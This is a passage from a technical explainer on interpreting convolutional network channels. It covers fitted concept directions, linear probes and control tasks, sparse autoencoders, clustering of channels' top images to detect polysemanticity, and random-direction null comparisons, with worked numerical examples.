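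$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb 1[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Positions that score above ½ count as part of the concept. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a muzzle channel, 1 for a fur channel and −2 for a hoof channel. A position where only the muzzle channel is on scores $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and counts as dog, while one where only the fur and hoof channels are on scores $\sigma(-1)=0.27$ and doesn't. With a single channel, activity in another channel can't count as evidence against a dog.

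Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and scored them on another. They also chose the best single channel for each concept on the training images, so neither method had an unfair look at the test. A second task, which asked only whether the concept appears somewhere in the image, covered 1,189 concepts. The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned weights did at least as well as the best single channel:

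| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Saying whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The combination often scored much higher than the best channel, up to four times as high for some colours. Most of the exceptions seem to come from a shortage of examples. In conv5, the combination was worse at detecting whether a concept was present for 133 concepts, 103 of which had 20 or fewer positive training images.

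A combination needs only some of a layer's channels. In conv5, performance at outlining objects peaked with about 16 channels, while most kinds of concept needed about 50 for the presence task. The useful channels were often ones that matched the concept fairly well alone. For 82% of the outlined concepts in conv5, a channel's weight correlated significantly with its own IoU. "Dog" therefore seems to be encoded mainly by a few dozen of the 256 channels, some of which detect dogs fairly well alone, and combining them reduces their individual errors.

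The dog results also show the recall problem from the previous section. The best single channel had an IoU of 0 on many dog images, often because no position passed the threshold. When Fong and Vedaldi sampled images from the whole range of nonzero scores, the combination usually gave a recognisable outline of the dog even at low scores, while the single channel did so only near the top of the range.

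However, the outlining weights were trained and scored only on images that contain the concept, so false alarms in pictures without dogs were not penalized. A direction for "furry animal" could therefore do very well at outlining dogs. The learned weights suggest that something like this happened. The concept with the closest weights to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the presence task, which did include pictures without dogs, the closest concepts were "muzzle" and "paw", and "cat" wasn't among the first five. The weights from the presence task are therefore better suited to detecting whether an image contains a dog, as opposed to outlining a dog already known to be there.

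### What a linear probe can show

The presence task is an example of a linear probe, which has the form

$$p(x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k(x)\Big)$$

where $\bar a_k(x)$ is the mean of channel $k$'s feature map and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe answers "yes" if $p(x)$ is above ½. In the earlier example with channels A and B, weights of 1 and −1 with $b=-2.5$ give the dog 0.92 and the cat and the car 0.08 each.

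High accuracy on held-out images is good evidence for claim (a), that the property can be read from the whole layer. It isn't evidence for the claims about single channels, as the rotation test makes clear. If $Q$ is a rotation, then

$$\langle w,a\rangle=\langle Qw,\,Qa\rangle$$

so a probe with rotated weights does exactly as well on the rotated layer. Its accuracy would be the same whether one channel detects dogs perfectly or every channel is a useless mixture.

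The probe's success is also not evidence for claim (d), that the network uses the property, because the probe's weights come from the experimenter's labels and not from the network's later layers. The probe may not even be detecting dogs. If most of the dog photographs in the labelled set show a lawn or a sofa, it can succeed by detecting lawns and sofas.

A probe's high score may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the layer encodes. A probe with 256 weights and a constant can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 257 images, barring coincidences in their responses, so a perfect score on a small training set isn't evidence that the layer encodes the property. Testing on held-out images detects this kind of memorising, but a probe can also memorise something that carries over to new images. If a layer represents each of 120 dog breeds in its own way, with nothing in common between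 them, a probe could learn the list of breeds and then pass a test on new photographs of the same breeds.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for this problem in 2019, in work on language models. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on made-up labels, such as a random label for each word that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They then compare the two results:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real property}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

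For images, one could pick 120 ImageNet categories at random, label them all "yes", and test the probe on new pictures from the same categories. Suppose the probe scores 95% on dogs. If it also scores 93% on a random list that includes strawberries and school buses, the layer may hold only enough information to tell categories apart, and the probe may have learned which ones to accept. If it scores 60% on the random list, the dog pictures share something that the pictures on the random list don't. That could still be something simple like fur texture, so the same comparison is worth running on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

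Explaining a network with probes or fitted directions also depends on the labelled concepts being easier to learn than the categories they are supposed to explain. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) reports that the concepts are often harder to learn. If a probe detects muzzles less reliably than the network detects dogs, it is doubtful that the network uses the muzzle direction to detect dogs.

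### Directions without labels

Methods that start from a list of concepts can find only what somebody thought to label. Principal component analysis needs no labels. The first component is the direction, with weights of total length 1, along which responses vary most from image to image:

$$u_1=\underset{\lVert u\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{Var}\big(\langle\phi(x),u\rangle\big)$$

Each later component has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

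Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compared the components of each AlexNet layer with its channels and units. They chose points along each direction, from low to high, and for each point found the image patches whose responses were closest to it, giving a strip of pictures that should change gradually from left to right. They showed 22 people two versions of each strip, one in the right order and one shuffled, and asked which was coherent. In every layer, people did better on average with components than with single channels or units, most clearly in conv2 and the first two layers after the convolutions.

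This favours combined directions, but the task tests for smooth change rather than for a property. A strip that runs from grass through sand to sky could be easy to put in order even if it matches no yes-or-no description. The task does have the advantage of covering the whole range of responses.

Dey and colleagues also measured how much of a layer's variance each set of directions captures. In the first layer after the convolutions, 42 components capture 80% of the variance, while capturing the same share takes the 2,782 most variable units. Fewer components are necessarily needed, since the method picks them to capture as much variance as possible. But the size of the gap shows that the units in this layer mostly vary together, so examining them one by one means looking at the same few dozen patterns repeatedly.

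Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human judge with a formula. Their interpretability index for a direction is the average similarity, as measured by another network, between the five images that respond most strongly along it. They found directions with k-means, an algorithm that groups the images' lists of responses into a chosen number of clusters, and used each cluster's centre as a direction. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, these directions had a higher average index than the layer's 256 channels. Their average was also higher than that of directions found by principal component analysis, two other standard decompositions and a sparse autoencoder, a method described below.

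This result is hard to generalise to properties such as "a dog is present". The similarity score agreed reasonably well with human choices only in early layers, so Klindt and colleagues analysed only one early layer, where features are more likely to represent edges and colours than animals. The comparison also favours k-means over methods with other aims, because k-means looks for groups of similar images and the index gives higher scores for that similarity. In a simulated version of a test where people predict which image activates a direction, the advantage over channels was largest when "similar" meant similar in colour. It was smaller when "similar" meant belonging to the same category, which is the comparison closest to "a dog is present".

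One of their smaller experiments agrees well with the rotation test. They put the channels' responses on a common scale, added them together for every pair of channels, and compared the index of each sum with that of the better channel in the pair. Most sums scored lower, but a fair number scored higher. The channels that scored worst alone could gain the most from being combined with another.

### More properties than channels

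One explanation for why channels beat random directions but lose to chosen ones is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more properties than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. Four channels are enough to show the idea. Each of six objects switches on a different pair:

| Object | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
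| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every channel here is polysemantic, since it responds equally to three unrelated objects. But the sum of channels 1 and 2 is 2 for a dog and at most 1 for any other single object, so a threshold of 1.5 identifies dogs. The threshold fails if a car and a boat appear together, because they switch on all four channels and the sum is again 2. With one pair of channels per property, 256 channels could encode up to 32,640 properties, but this superposition works only if few of the properties occur in the same image.

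A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It is a small network that turns a layer's responses $a$ into a longer list $z$ and then rebuilds the responses from it:

$$z=\max(0,\,Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=Dz+c$$

Training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$. The first term is small when the copy $\hat a$ is close to $a$. The second grows with the size and number of the nonzero entries in $z$, so the network learns to describe each image with only a few of them. Each column of $D$ is a direction. In the toy layer, six columns would be enough, one per object, and each picture of a single object would need only one active entry.

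The best human evidence for this family of methods in convolutional networks comes from a related technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, which Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues used in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes responses as a sum of a few learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers. They preferred it because its results depend less on the settings, and because responses after the threshold are never negative, whereas a sparse autoencoder can learn directions with negative values, which those responses can't have.

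The researchers took 80 channels from across the layers of a ResNet50 and 80 from a VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet. For each channel, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's responses to those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images with high responses on one side and nine with low responses on the other, and had to say which of two new images belonged with the high group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

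| Network | Single channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched version is meant to fix a flaw in the original. If all the high images show monkeys and none of the low ones do, people can answer correctly by separating monkeys from other things, without noticing what pattern the channel responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore drew the low images from the same categories as the high ones, or from related categories if there weren't enough, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

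With matched categories in ResNet50, people's margin over guessing was about a third larger for learned directions than for single channels (35.1 points against 26.2). Accuracy for learned directions also rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38), while the trend for channels wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice between channels and learned directions therefore matters more in later layers, where properties such as "a dog is present" are expected to be encoded.

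These accuracies measure how easily people recognise a common pattern near the top of the range, since the high images came from each direction's top 150. They don't measure recall, so a learned direction could score highly in this test and still miss most dogs. Single channels also did far better than chance, which is evidence against the idea that superposition makes them uninterpretable.

### Patterns in the photographs or in the network

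Principal component analysis, k-means, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all produce a compact description of a layer's responses. Because those responses depend on the photographs as well as on the network, the description can reflect regularities in the photographs that the network never uses.

Suppose the later layers of a network use an animal's species (dog or cat) and its color (black or white) separately. A sparse autoencoder could describe a black dog with two active entries, "dog" and "black", or with one, "black dog". If all directions have length 1 and the directions for the two properties are at right angles, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first description and √2, or about 1.4, for the second. The autoencoder will therefore tend to find four directions for the four combinations and none for "dog", although the network uses "dog". The layer's responses would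 not reveal this mistake, because the evidence is in the weights of the later layers.

Klindt and colleagues repeated their analysis on untrained networks, and the k-means directions again had a higher index than the channels. An untrained network hasn't learned anything about dogs or cars, so at least part of the advantage must come from the images and the general design of the network.

Two of the studies tested whether the network depends on the directions they found. Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the network's category scores are to a small change along each direction. The learned directions had about as much influence as the matching channels in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG-16. Dey and colleagues switched directions off, starting with those of highest variance. In most AlexNet layers, accuracy fell faster when they switched off components than when they switched off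 single channels or units.

Both results make it likely that the network uses the learned directions, but they don't establish which property a direction stands for. In the example with black dogs, the "black dog" direction overlaps with the "dog" direction that the later layers use. Switching off the "black dog" direction would halve the dog signal even for white dogs, making the network worse at recognising dogs in general. An experimenter could easily take that drop as confirmation that the network represents black dogs as a separate property.

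## Sorting a channel's images into clusters

A late layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) has a channel whose top-activating images show dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps some boats. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives it as an example of polysemanticity. The channel would get a mediocre score as a detector of "a dog is present", because the poles count as false alarms, and we couldn't tell from the score that the false alarms share a theme.

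Researchers use a clustering algorithm to sort a channel's top-activating images into groups, and a person then looks for a property that the images in each group share. If this works, researchers can replace one vague description of the channel ("noses, poles, maybe boats") with two or three precise ones and test each separately.

### How the sorting works

Most versions follow the same steps:

1. Collect the images, or patches of images, that give the channel its highest responses.
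2. Describe each one by a vector, which is just a list of numbers. A common choice is the responses of all the channels in the same layer.
3. Choose a distance between vectors, usually the ordinary straight-line distance.
4. Run a clustering algorithm.
5. Discard outliers and very small groups.
6. Look at each remaining group and name it.

For step 4, k-means needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ guesses for the groups' centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the total squared distance between the vectors $v_i$ and the centres $\mu_j$ of their groups $C_j$, or leaves it the same:

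$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i\in C_j}\lVert v_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

The algorithm normally returns $k$ groups even if the images don't fall into groups. Suppose four images have vectors evenly spaced along a line, at 1, 2, 3 and 4. With $k=2$, the best division is {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The average distance is 1 within a group and 2 between groups, which looks like a decent separation even though no gap in the data is wider than the others.

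Agglomerative clustering starts with each image as its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until the closest pair is further apart than a chosen threshold. HDBSCAN, a density method, groups images whose vectors lie in the same crowded region and leaves images in sparse regions ungrouped. The user doesn't have to choose $k$ for either algorithm, but still has to set a merging threshold for the first or a minimum cluster size for the second, which largely determines the number of groups.

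In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used an early version of this procedure on a network closely related to AlexNet. For each hidden unit, they took the top 1,000 of 50,000 validation images, compressed each image's vector to two numbers, and ran k-means with a hand-chosen $k$. One unit in the first layer after the convolutions had turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks among its top 15 images. They suggested "something underwater" as a description, but couldn't tell whether the unit responds to that broad property or whether a larger $k$ would have separated the turtles from the divers. Two methods for tracing which pixels activated the unit didn't resolve this.

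### Apples, sports fields and three nets

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-set $k$ with a distance threshold. They used InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and 130 random images from each ImageNet category. The layer they studied is near the end of the network and has 2,048 channels, so averaging each feature map turned every image into a vector of 2,048 numbers.

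For each channel, they took the top 100 images and ran agglomerative clustering with a threshold of 15 to find the number of groups for k-means. After k-means, they removed images far from their group's centre and dropped any group with fewer than five images left. They then averaged the vectors in each remaining group and scaled the average to length 1. The result is the group's "concept vector", a direction in the sense used earlier.

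| Channel | What its top images show | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Apples; sports scenes; three net-like patterns | 2 |
| 5 | Peacocks; vans | 2 |
| 1 | Underwater scenes; scuba divers | 2 |
| 16 | Elliptical shapes from many categories | 1 |
| 13 | Dark backgrounds | 1 |

Channel 35 is the paper's main example of a polysemantic channel. The threshold produced three groups, but the group of nets was removed because it had fewer than the minimum of five images. Only 52 of the 100 images remained after cleaning, so "apples and sports" describes about half of the channel's top images. The rest may be noise or may contain further meanings too rare to pass the filter.

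The number of meanings a channel has depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses. Channel 1's images form two groups at thresholds from about 14 to 17 and one group, "underwater", above that. O'Mahony and colleagues reasonably see the threshold as a useful control over how fine the concepts are, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously in the layer.

The threshold also can't be chosen separately from the number of images. O'Mahony and colleagues used Ward's criterion, which merges the groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. In common software, the Ward distance between groups $A$ and $B$ is

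$$D(A,B)=\sqrt{\frac{2|A||B|}{|A|+|B|}}\;\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert$$

With two groups of 50, the square root is about 7.1, so a threshold of 15 keeps them separate if their centres are more than 2.1 apart. With two groups of 200, the square root is about 14.1, and the centres only need to be about 1.06 apart. Repeating the analysis with the top 400 images and the same threshold would therefore tend to find more meanings per channel. Small groups need a wider gap, so three images would have to lie about 6.2 away from the other 97 to count as separate.

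O'Mahony and colleagues tested the resulting directions on eight people, three of them experts in the field, using the images that scored highest along each concept vector. In four questions, participants had to spot an intruder among images from another direction, and everyone was right every time. In four others, they judged a proposed label and agreed with it in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The one dissenter preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

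The results are good, but the test was very small. It didn't include images from the original channels or from random directions, and Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions also produce coherent sets of top images. The test shows that the directions have recognisable top images, but not that clustering was needed to get them.

They also found that the images' vectors had a much higher cosine similarity with the concept vector than with the channel's own direction, but this was almost bound to happen. A concept vector is an average of such vectors, while the channel's direction has a 1 in one position and 0 in the other 2,047. Even if the channel responds ten times as strongly as every other channel, the cosine between an image's vector and the channel's direction is only $10/\sqrt{100+2047}$, or about 0.22.

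### Clusters from a whole layer

Black and colleagues clustered a sample of responses from a whole layer rather than starting from one channel's top images. Each vector held the channels' responses at a single position in a middle layer of InceptionV1, and they grouped these vectors with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. They report that most of the clusters had a single meaning, such as a specific type of animal.

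Black and colleagues judged this themselves and present it as an observation, without a count of clusters, outside raters or a baseline. They did pick the clusters they show at random from those with enough images. They also compared a trained network with an untrained one, but this comparison didn't test the clusters. They measured the density of boundaries between polytopes, which are regions of the space of responses where the later layers act as a single linear formula. In the trained network, but not the untrained one, these boundaries were slightly denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category.

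In their theory, neighbouring regions differ by one unit switching on or off, so later layers process nearby responses almost identically. Black and colleagues therefore expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close responses to find clusters with one meaning. But shrinking a cluster can always make it purer. A cluster of Labradors facing left has one meaning, though a much narrower one than "a dog is present". To judge the result, one would also need to know how large the clusters were and how many positions HDBSCAN left out.

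ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the photographs of one category into segments, such as an ear or a patch of grass, and clusters the segments by the network's responses to them. This separates a dog from its lawn, which clustering whole photographs can't do. ACE doesn't start from a channel either, so a cluster of dog ears doesn't identify a channel that responds to them. O'Mahony and colleagues took their outlier step from ACE.

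### Grouping images by what drives the channel

Clustering on a layer's responses has a weakness if the aim is to understand one channel. The vector describes everything in the picture, including things the channel ignores. Take a channel that adds up the responses of a muzzle channel and a pole channel in the layer below, and gives no weight to a water channel:

| Image | Muzzle | Pole | Water | Response |
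|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog by a lake | 5 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Dog on a sofa | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mooring post in a lake | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Lamp post in a street | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two dog pictures are 9 apart, but the dog by the lake is about 7.1 from the mooring post. With $k=2$, k-means on these three numbers puts the lake pictures in one group and the dry ones in the other. A person might then report that the channel responds to lakes, even though water has no effect on it.

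Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, avoid this by clustering contributions. For channel $k$ and each channel $i$ in the layer below, they compute

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

which is the lower channel's response $A_i$ multiplied by how much a small change in it would change $A_k$. In the example, the derivative is the weight, so the contributions are (5, 0, 0) for both dogs and (0, 5, 0) for both posts. The water drops out, and k-means separates dogs from posts. A new picture joins the group whose centre is closest to its own contributions, so the groups can also sort images that weren't used to make them.

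Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, using the top 100 images per channel and $k=2$. In ResNet-50, one channel's images split into printed letters and orcas, another's into dog faces and horizontal lines of text, and a third's into birds' wings and pairs of dogs. Fixing $k$ also caused errors, because k-means split channels 141 and 1177 into two groups each when they seem to have three meanings.

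To score the groups, they cropped each image to the part relevant to the channel and passed the crop through CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images to give similar pictures similar vectors. CLIP distances should be small within good groups and large between them. Clustering by contributions scored better than the activation-based clustering of O'Mahony and colleagues, and the ranking was the same for $k$ from 2 to 5. It scored nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another general-purpose image model.

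Part of the advantage may come from the cropping. CLIP processed only the relevant part of each picture, while the activations described the whole picture, so a method that ignores backgrounds will agree better with CLIP. Favoring such a method seems right if the question is what one channel responds to, but no people took part in the scoring, and Dreyer and colleagues list human feedback as future work.

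### Dogs, toy windmills and triangles

The methods give different results for some ResNet-50 channels, including channel 271, whose top images include dogs and toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs in one group and the windmills in another, so someone using CLIP would report a polysemantic channel with "dog" as one of its two meanings. The contributions indicate that the channel responds to both for the same reason. Dreyer and colleagues think it responds to the triangular shapes of dogs' ears and windmill blades.

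If they are right, "dog" is the wrong label even though the cluster contains only dogs. CLIP, not the channel, sorts the pictures by the objects in them. "Triangles" is also only an interpretation of the gallery, and pictures of plain triangles would test it better than either clustering.

Clustering images with an outside model can produce groups that people can name even when the channel encodes no such property. If 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, about 12 of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs will show dogs. CLIP gives those 12 similar vectors, so with enough groups the algorithm will tend to put them together, and a person will correctly name the group "dogs". If the 100 photographs had been a channel's top images, the same group would have looked like one of the channel's meanings. A channel's clusters therefore need a null comparison, such as clusters of randomly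 chosen images.

Clustering images by the network's own responses can have the same problem, because a trained layer places similar images close together whichever channel selected them. Dreyer and colleagues found a related problem when many of a channel's top images came from one ImageNet category, such as "custard apple" or "lacewing". Activation-based clustering put that category in one group and all the other images in a second group, whose only common feature was that they didn't belong to that category.

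Clustering by contributions sometimes failed in the same way. For the lacewing channel and one dominated by buckeyes (the seeds of a kind of chestnut), the images from the main category were so close together that they formed their own group, and the result again differed from CLIP's. It isn't obvious which grouping is correct. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal should be to separate things that look different or things that the network treats differently. The second goal is the relevant one for finding out what a channel encodes, and a method that achieves it will sometimes get a lower CLIP score as a result.

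### Splitting a channel without changing the network

Grouping images only describes a channel's possible meanings. Two later studies turn each group into a separate channel, so researchers can measure the response for each proposed meaning.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from category labels. They look for a ResNet-50 channel that matters to two ImageNet categories and, for each category, average the contributions the channel receives from lower channels across that category's images. If the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5, they call the channel polysemantic. This rule sensibly treats a channel that responds to two dog breeds through the same lower channels as having one meaning, whereas Gale and colleagues would have counted images of one breed as false alarms.

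Channel 1660 responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. Write its incoming weights as $w_1+w_2+w_s$, where $w_1$ matters mainly for clocks, $w_2$ mainly for cauliflowers, and $w_s$ is the rest. The new clock channel gets $w_1+w_s$ and the new cauliflower channel gets $w_2+w_s$. Since $w_s$ now appears twice, a third channel subtracts it once:

$$(w_1+w_s)+(w_2+w_s)-w_s = w_1+w_2+w_s$$

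The split reproduces the original response exactly, so the network's output doesn't change. Hesse and colleagues used images left out of the split to test every channel that met their criterion. On average, the new channels gave 114% and 125% of the original response to their own category, and −9% and −21% to the other category. The split therefore works on new photographs, but only for pairs of ImageNet categories that the researchers had already labelled.

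In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) remove the need for labels. For each unit, they collect the positions with the highest responses, compute the contribution vectors, scale them to length 1 and cluster them with HDBSCAN. They then divide the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per cluster. Each weight goes to the subunits for the cluster or clusters where its contribution is clearly largest. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally.

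In the example with dogs and posts, the weights (1, 1, 0) would become (1, 0, 0) for a muzzle subunit and (0, 1, 0) for a pole subunit. These sum to the original weights, so accuracy stays the same. But any other split with the same sum, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.8, 0), would also preserve accuracy. Preserving accuracy is useful for working with the subunits, but it isn't evidence that they are meaningful.

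That evidence has to come from the other measurements. The main ones are for DINOv2, which is a transformer and not a convolutional network, so they bear only indirectly on feature maps:

| | Original units | DUNE subunits |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Similarity of the top 100 images | 36.2 | 64.9 |
| Share of comparisons won, with three AI models as judges | 42.8% | 66.9% |
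| Correlation between predicted and actual response | 10.5% | 34.1% |

The last row is the most informative because it covers the whole range of responses. Another model estimates how strongly a named concept is present in each held-out image, and these estimates are used to predict the unit's responses. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Splitting the units into subunits more than tripled the score, to 0.34. The named concept still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a subunit's response, though errors in the model's estimates probably lower this figure.

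As a control, Bağcı and colleagues divided each unit's weights at random. The random subunits did substantially worse on all three measures of meaning, so the gain doesn't come only from having more units. They then clustered the raw activations and used the cluster centres as directions. These directions beat DUNE on the similarity of top images, which is measured in the same space that produced the centres, but did worse on the other two measures. Klindt and colleagues' similarity index favoured k-means for much the same reason.

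### How common polysemantic channels are

The studies differ widely on how many channels have more than one meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues say that most of the channels they analysed in InceptionV3 were polysemantic to some degree. Dreyer and colleagues found that clustering made a large difference for only a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 channels and concluded that most have roughly one meaning. In one of the DUNE experiments, the algorithm split 673 of the layer's 768 units.

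The networks differ, which could explain some of this, but so do the choices:

| Study | What was clustered | Vector | Number of groups depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Top 1,000 images per hidden unit | Same layer's responses, compressed | $k$, set by hand |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | Top 100 images per channel | Same layer's responses | Merging threshold |
| Black and colleagues | Positions sampled from a whole layer | Same layer's responses | HDBSCAN settings |
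| Dreyer and colleagues | Top 100 images per channel | Contributions from the layer below | $k=2$, with 3 to 5 also tried |
| Bağcı and colleagues | Top 400,000 positions per unit | Contributions from the layer below | HDBSCAN settings |

The image sets are hardly comparable. O'Mahony and colleagues used the top 100 of 130,000 images, or less than 0.1%. The DUNE experiments kept two random positions from each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images, so 400,000 is about 15% of the 2.6 million positions. A unit's top 15% will usually include more kinds of things than its top 0.1%, so a clustering algorithm will find more groups in it.

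With HDBSCAN, the researcher's choices still affect the number of clusters. Bağcı and colleagues describe the method as finding the number of meanings from the data, and the number does vary from unit to unit, but they chose the average. They wanted about eight subunits per original unit, to match the size of the sparse autoencoders they compared against, and adjusted the minimum cluster size or the number of positions until they reached that average. They also used a setting that keeps the finest groups in the hierarchy. The count of 673 units is therefore weak evidence of how many units in that layer are polysemantic in the everyday sense.

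For a single channel, reporting the range of thresholds over which the top images form separate clusters is safer than reporting the number of clusters. Channel 35's top images separate into apples and sports scenes over a wide range of thresholds, from about 16 to 28, which someone else can check. The two groups in channel 1 merge at about 17, so they are much weaker evidence of two meanings.

### Whether the same clusters come back

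A cluster that disappears when someone reruns the algorithm or uses new images is a poor basis for a claim about a channel. k-means can produce different clusters from different starting guesses. Agglomerative clustering has no random start, but its clusters depend just as much on the choice of images.

To measure repeatability, Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, paired up the resulting directions and averaged their cosine similarity. DUNE scored 91.7%, while the sparse autoencoders, which began from different random settings each time, ranged from 13% to 87%. DUNE has no random start, but it still fell short of 100% because of small numerical differences in the computation and a penalty for runs that found different numbers of clusters. It is slightly worrying that the number of clusters varied at all, since the inputs were identical.

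This test kept the images fixed, but Bağcı and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on three random samples of positions. The average similarity of top images barely changed (64.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5). The subunits were therefore about equally coherent each time, but they may not have been the same subunits. One sample could divide a unit into dogs, violins and oceans, and another into puppies, guitars and boats, with the same average score.

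The evidence on whether different methods produce the same clusters is mixed. O'Mahony and colleagues report that a two-dimensional map of the images agreed with their k-means groups, but both came from the same vectors. For DUNE, replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered two of the three measures of meaning and slightly raised the third. This compares only the average quality of the groups, so their memberships could still differ a good deal. When Dreyer and colleagues compared memberships across vector spaces, they found the conflicts over lacewings and toy windmills.

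A stricter check counts the pairs of images on which two clusterings agree, meaning that both put the two images together or both keep them apart. In the example with the lake, the grouping by water and the grouping by dogs and posts agree on only two of the six pairs. To apply this check to a channel's "dog" cluster, a researcher would take two separate sets of photographs and cluster each one. The researcher would then sort the second set again, using the cluster centres from the first, and count the pairs on which the two groupings of the second set agree.

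## Patterns found by chance and how to rule them out

A "dog" cluster that reappears on new photographs may still reflect how the layer groups photographs in general, rather than anything specific to the channel. Null comparisons test for this by measuring how often the same analysis produces a convincing result where there is nothing to find. The clearest example comes from a language model, but the design would work just as well for images.

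### The same patterns in random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, the counterpart of a channel, and looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest values. Their 624,712 sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, two Wikipedia collections, and novels.

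Neuron 221 shows the problem, because its top sentences fit different patterns in different datasets. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

To measure how common such patterns are, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded whether the sentences had something in common. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron, some were the top sentences for a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not which kind of set it was. Two people judged each one:

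| Ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 | 2 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 | 11 |

The 14% rate for random sentences makes it unlikely that the annotators were imagining the patterns in the top sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so the patterns aren't evidence that individual neurons have meanings. If random sentences had been the only comparison, the difference between 80% and 14% would have looked like strong evidence that they do.

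Requiring two people to agree also reduced the number of chance patterns reported. One annotator from each pair, working alone, would have reported a pattern in about a third of the random sets (the four where both saw one, plus half of the 11 disputed sets). A researcher who names a channel's gallery alone will probably also report some patterns that arose by chance.

Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This average probably covers only a few neurons, because the 25 items in the table seem to be sets of sentences, not neurons, with five to eight sets from each dataset.

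Some of the change between datasets could also be harmless. In a photo collection without dogs, even a perfect dog channel's top-activating images show something else, but its responses to them should be much weaker than its responses to dogs. In BERT, one dataset's top ten responses were all stronger than the other's in 62% of comparisons between two datasets, so the weaker set may show only what came closest to the neuron's real meaning.

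Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes:

- The datasets occupy different regions of the space of responses. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the top sentences in each dataset come from different places.
- Similar sentences have similar lists of numbers, so the top sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble each other, as the top images did for Szegedy and colleagues' random directions.
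- Some people see patterns more readily than others. The most eager annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and the most cautious 0.56.

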